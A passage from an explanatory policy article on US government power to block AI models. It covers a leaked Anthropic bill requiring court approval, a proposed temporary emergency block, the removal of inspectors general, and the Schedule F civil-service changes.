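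Anthropic had been circulating a confidential bill in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October. Under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The bill would not require model evaluators to be licensed. It would also override some state laws, although Anthropic said that part was badly worded and would be rewritten.

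Requiring a judge's approval would make it much harder for a president to block a model for political reasons. If the draft's standard had applied to the Commerce Department's export letter in June, the government would have had to show a judge why the flaw in Fable 5 was so dangerous, and Anthropic could have argued that rival models could do the same things. But the draft would have prevented the letter only if it also stopped officials from using export controls to get around the court.

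Safety advocates called Anthropic's draft weaker than the main AI bill before Congress. They are right that limiting officials' discretion can weaken oversight. A developer usually knows more about its model than the government does, and a danger may be serious long before anyone can prove it is imminent. A model that could help someone design a biological weapon might cause no harm for months and then a great deal in a day, so officials who had to wait for proof might act too late. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in making its products hard to block.

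Congress could let officials block a model immediately for perhaps two weeks and require a judge's approval for a longer block. The judge could examine classified evidence privately and ask why similar models were still on sale. A president could still damage a rival by suspending its model on launch day, but would soon have to justify the decision. That seems better than requiring the government to prove that catastrophe is imminent before it can act at all.

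Neither bill would have changed the events of March, because Hegseth was deciding what the military would buy rather than which models a company could release.

### Inspectors general

Safeguards inside the government are supposed to work even when the president's party controls Congress. Since 1978 most large agencies have had an inspector general, who audits programmes, investigates misconduct and reports to both the agency's head and Congress. An inspector general cannot cancel an exclusion, and the JEDI report appeared almost six months after the disputed award. But such a report can give a company evidence it could not obtain itself.

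Since 2008, presidents have had to give Congress 30 days' notice before removing an inspector general. Trump removed several in 2020, and in December 2022 Congress also required detailed reasons. On 24 January 2025 Trump fired about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's, without notice. Eight sued, and in September Judge Ana Reyes held that he had broken the law. She refused to reinstate them because he could give notice and fire them again 30 days later.

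Presidents can argue for choosing their own inspectors general, since an inspector general can obstruct an administration as well as expose it. Ronald Reagan dismissed the inspectors general he inherited in 1981, though he later reappointed some. Under current law, a Democratic president could remove Trump's choices after 30 days. The defence secretary can also stop the Pentagon's inspector general from pursuing certain inquiries that involve military plans or intelligence, as long as Congress is told. An investigation into Anthropic's exclusion could easily involve both military plans and intelligence.

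### Career staff and Schedule F

Most of the people who evaluate bids and write risk assessments are career civil servants. An agency can normally dismiss them only for poor performance or misconduct, and they can appeal. These protections allow an official to tell a political superior that the evidence against a company is weak.

In October 2020 Trump created a job category, Schedule F, for career staff who influence policy. Employees in it would have lost most of their protection against dismissal. Biden revoked the order in January 2021, and in April 2024 his personnel office issued a regulation to make the change harder to repeat. Trump restored the category on his first day back in office, under the name Schedule Policy/Career. His personnel office took a little over a year to replace Biden's regulation, and its February 2026 rule covers an estimated 50,000 jobs.

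The administration argues that elected leaders cannot carry out their policies if staff who disagree can delay those policies without consequences. It also says agencies may not use the category to dismiss people for their political loyalties, but an employee who loses the right to appeal has little practical way to enforce that promise. The House moved in the same direction this summer when it adopted an amendment by Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, that would forbid the Pentagon to place any political appointee under a career civilian, except in the defence secretary's own office. The amendment passed by voice vote, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*, a list of floor amendments.

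These changes would weaken the requirement in Whitesides's amendment for a written recommendation from procurement officials. In Anthropic's case, the man negotiating the contract also wrote the assessment against the company. A separate opinion would have helped only if its author could disagree with Hegseth without losing the job. The amendment names the agency's chief acquisition officer, and the nearest equivalent at the Pentagon is a political appointee.

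A Democratic president could begin restoring the protections in 2029, but would have a reason to wait, because while Trump's rule remained in force, new officials could use it to dismiss policy staff whom his administration had hired or promoted. Biden had less reason to wait when he abolished Schedule F in his first week, because no agency had yet moved anyone into it.
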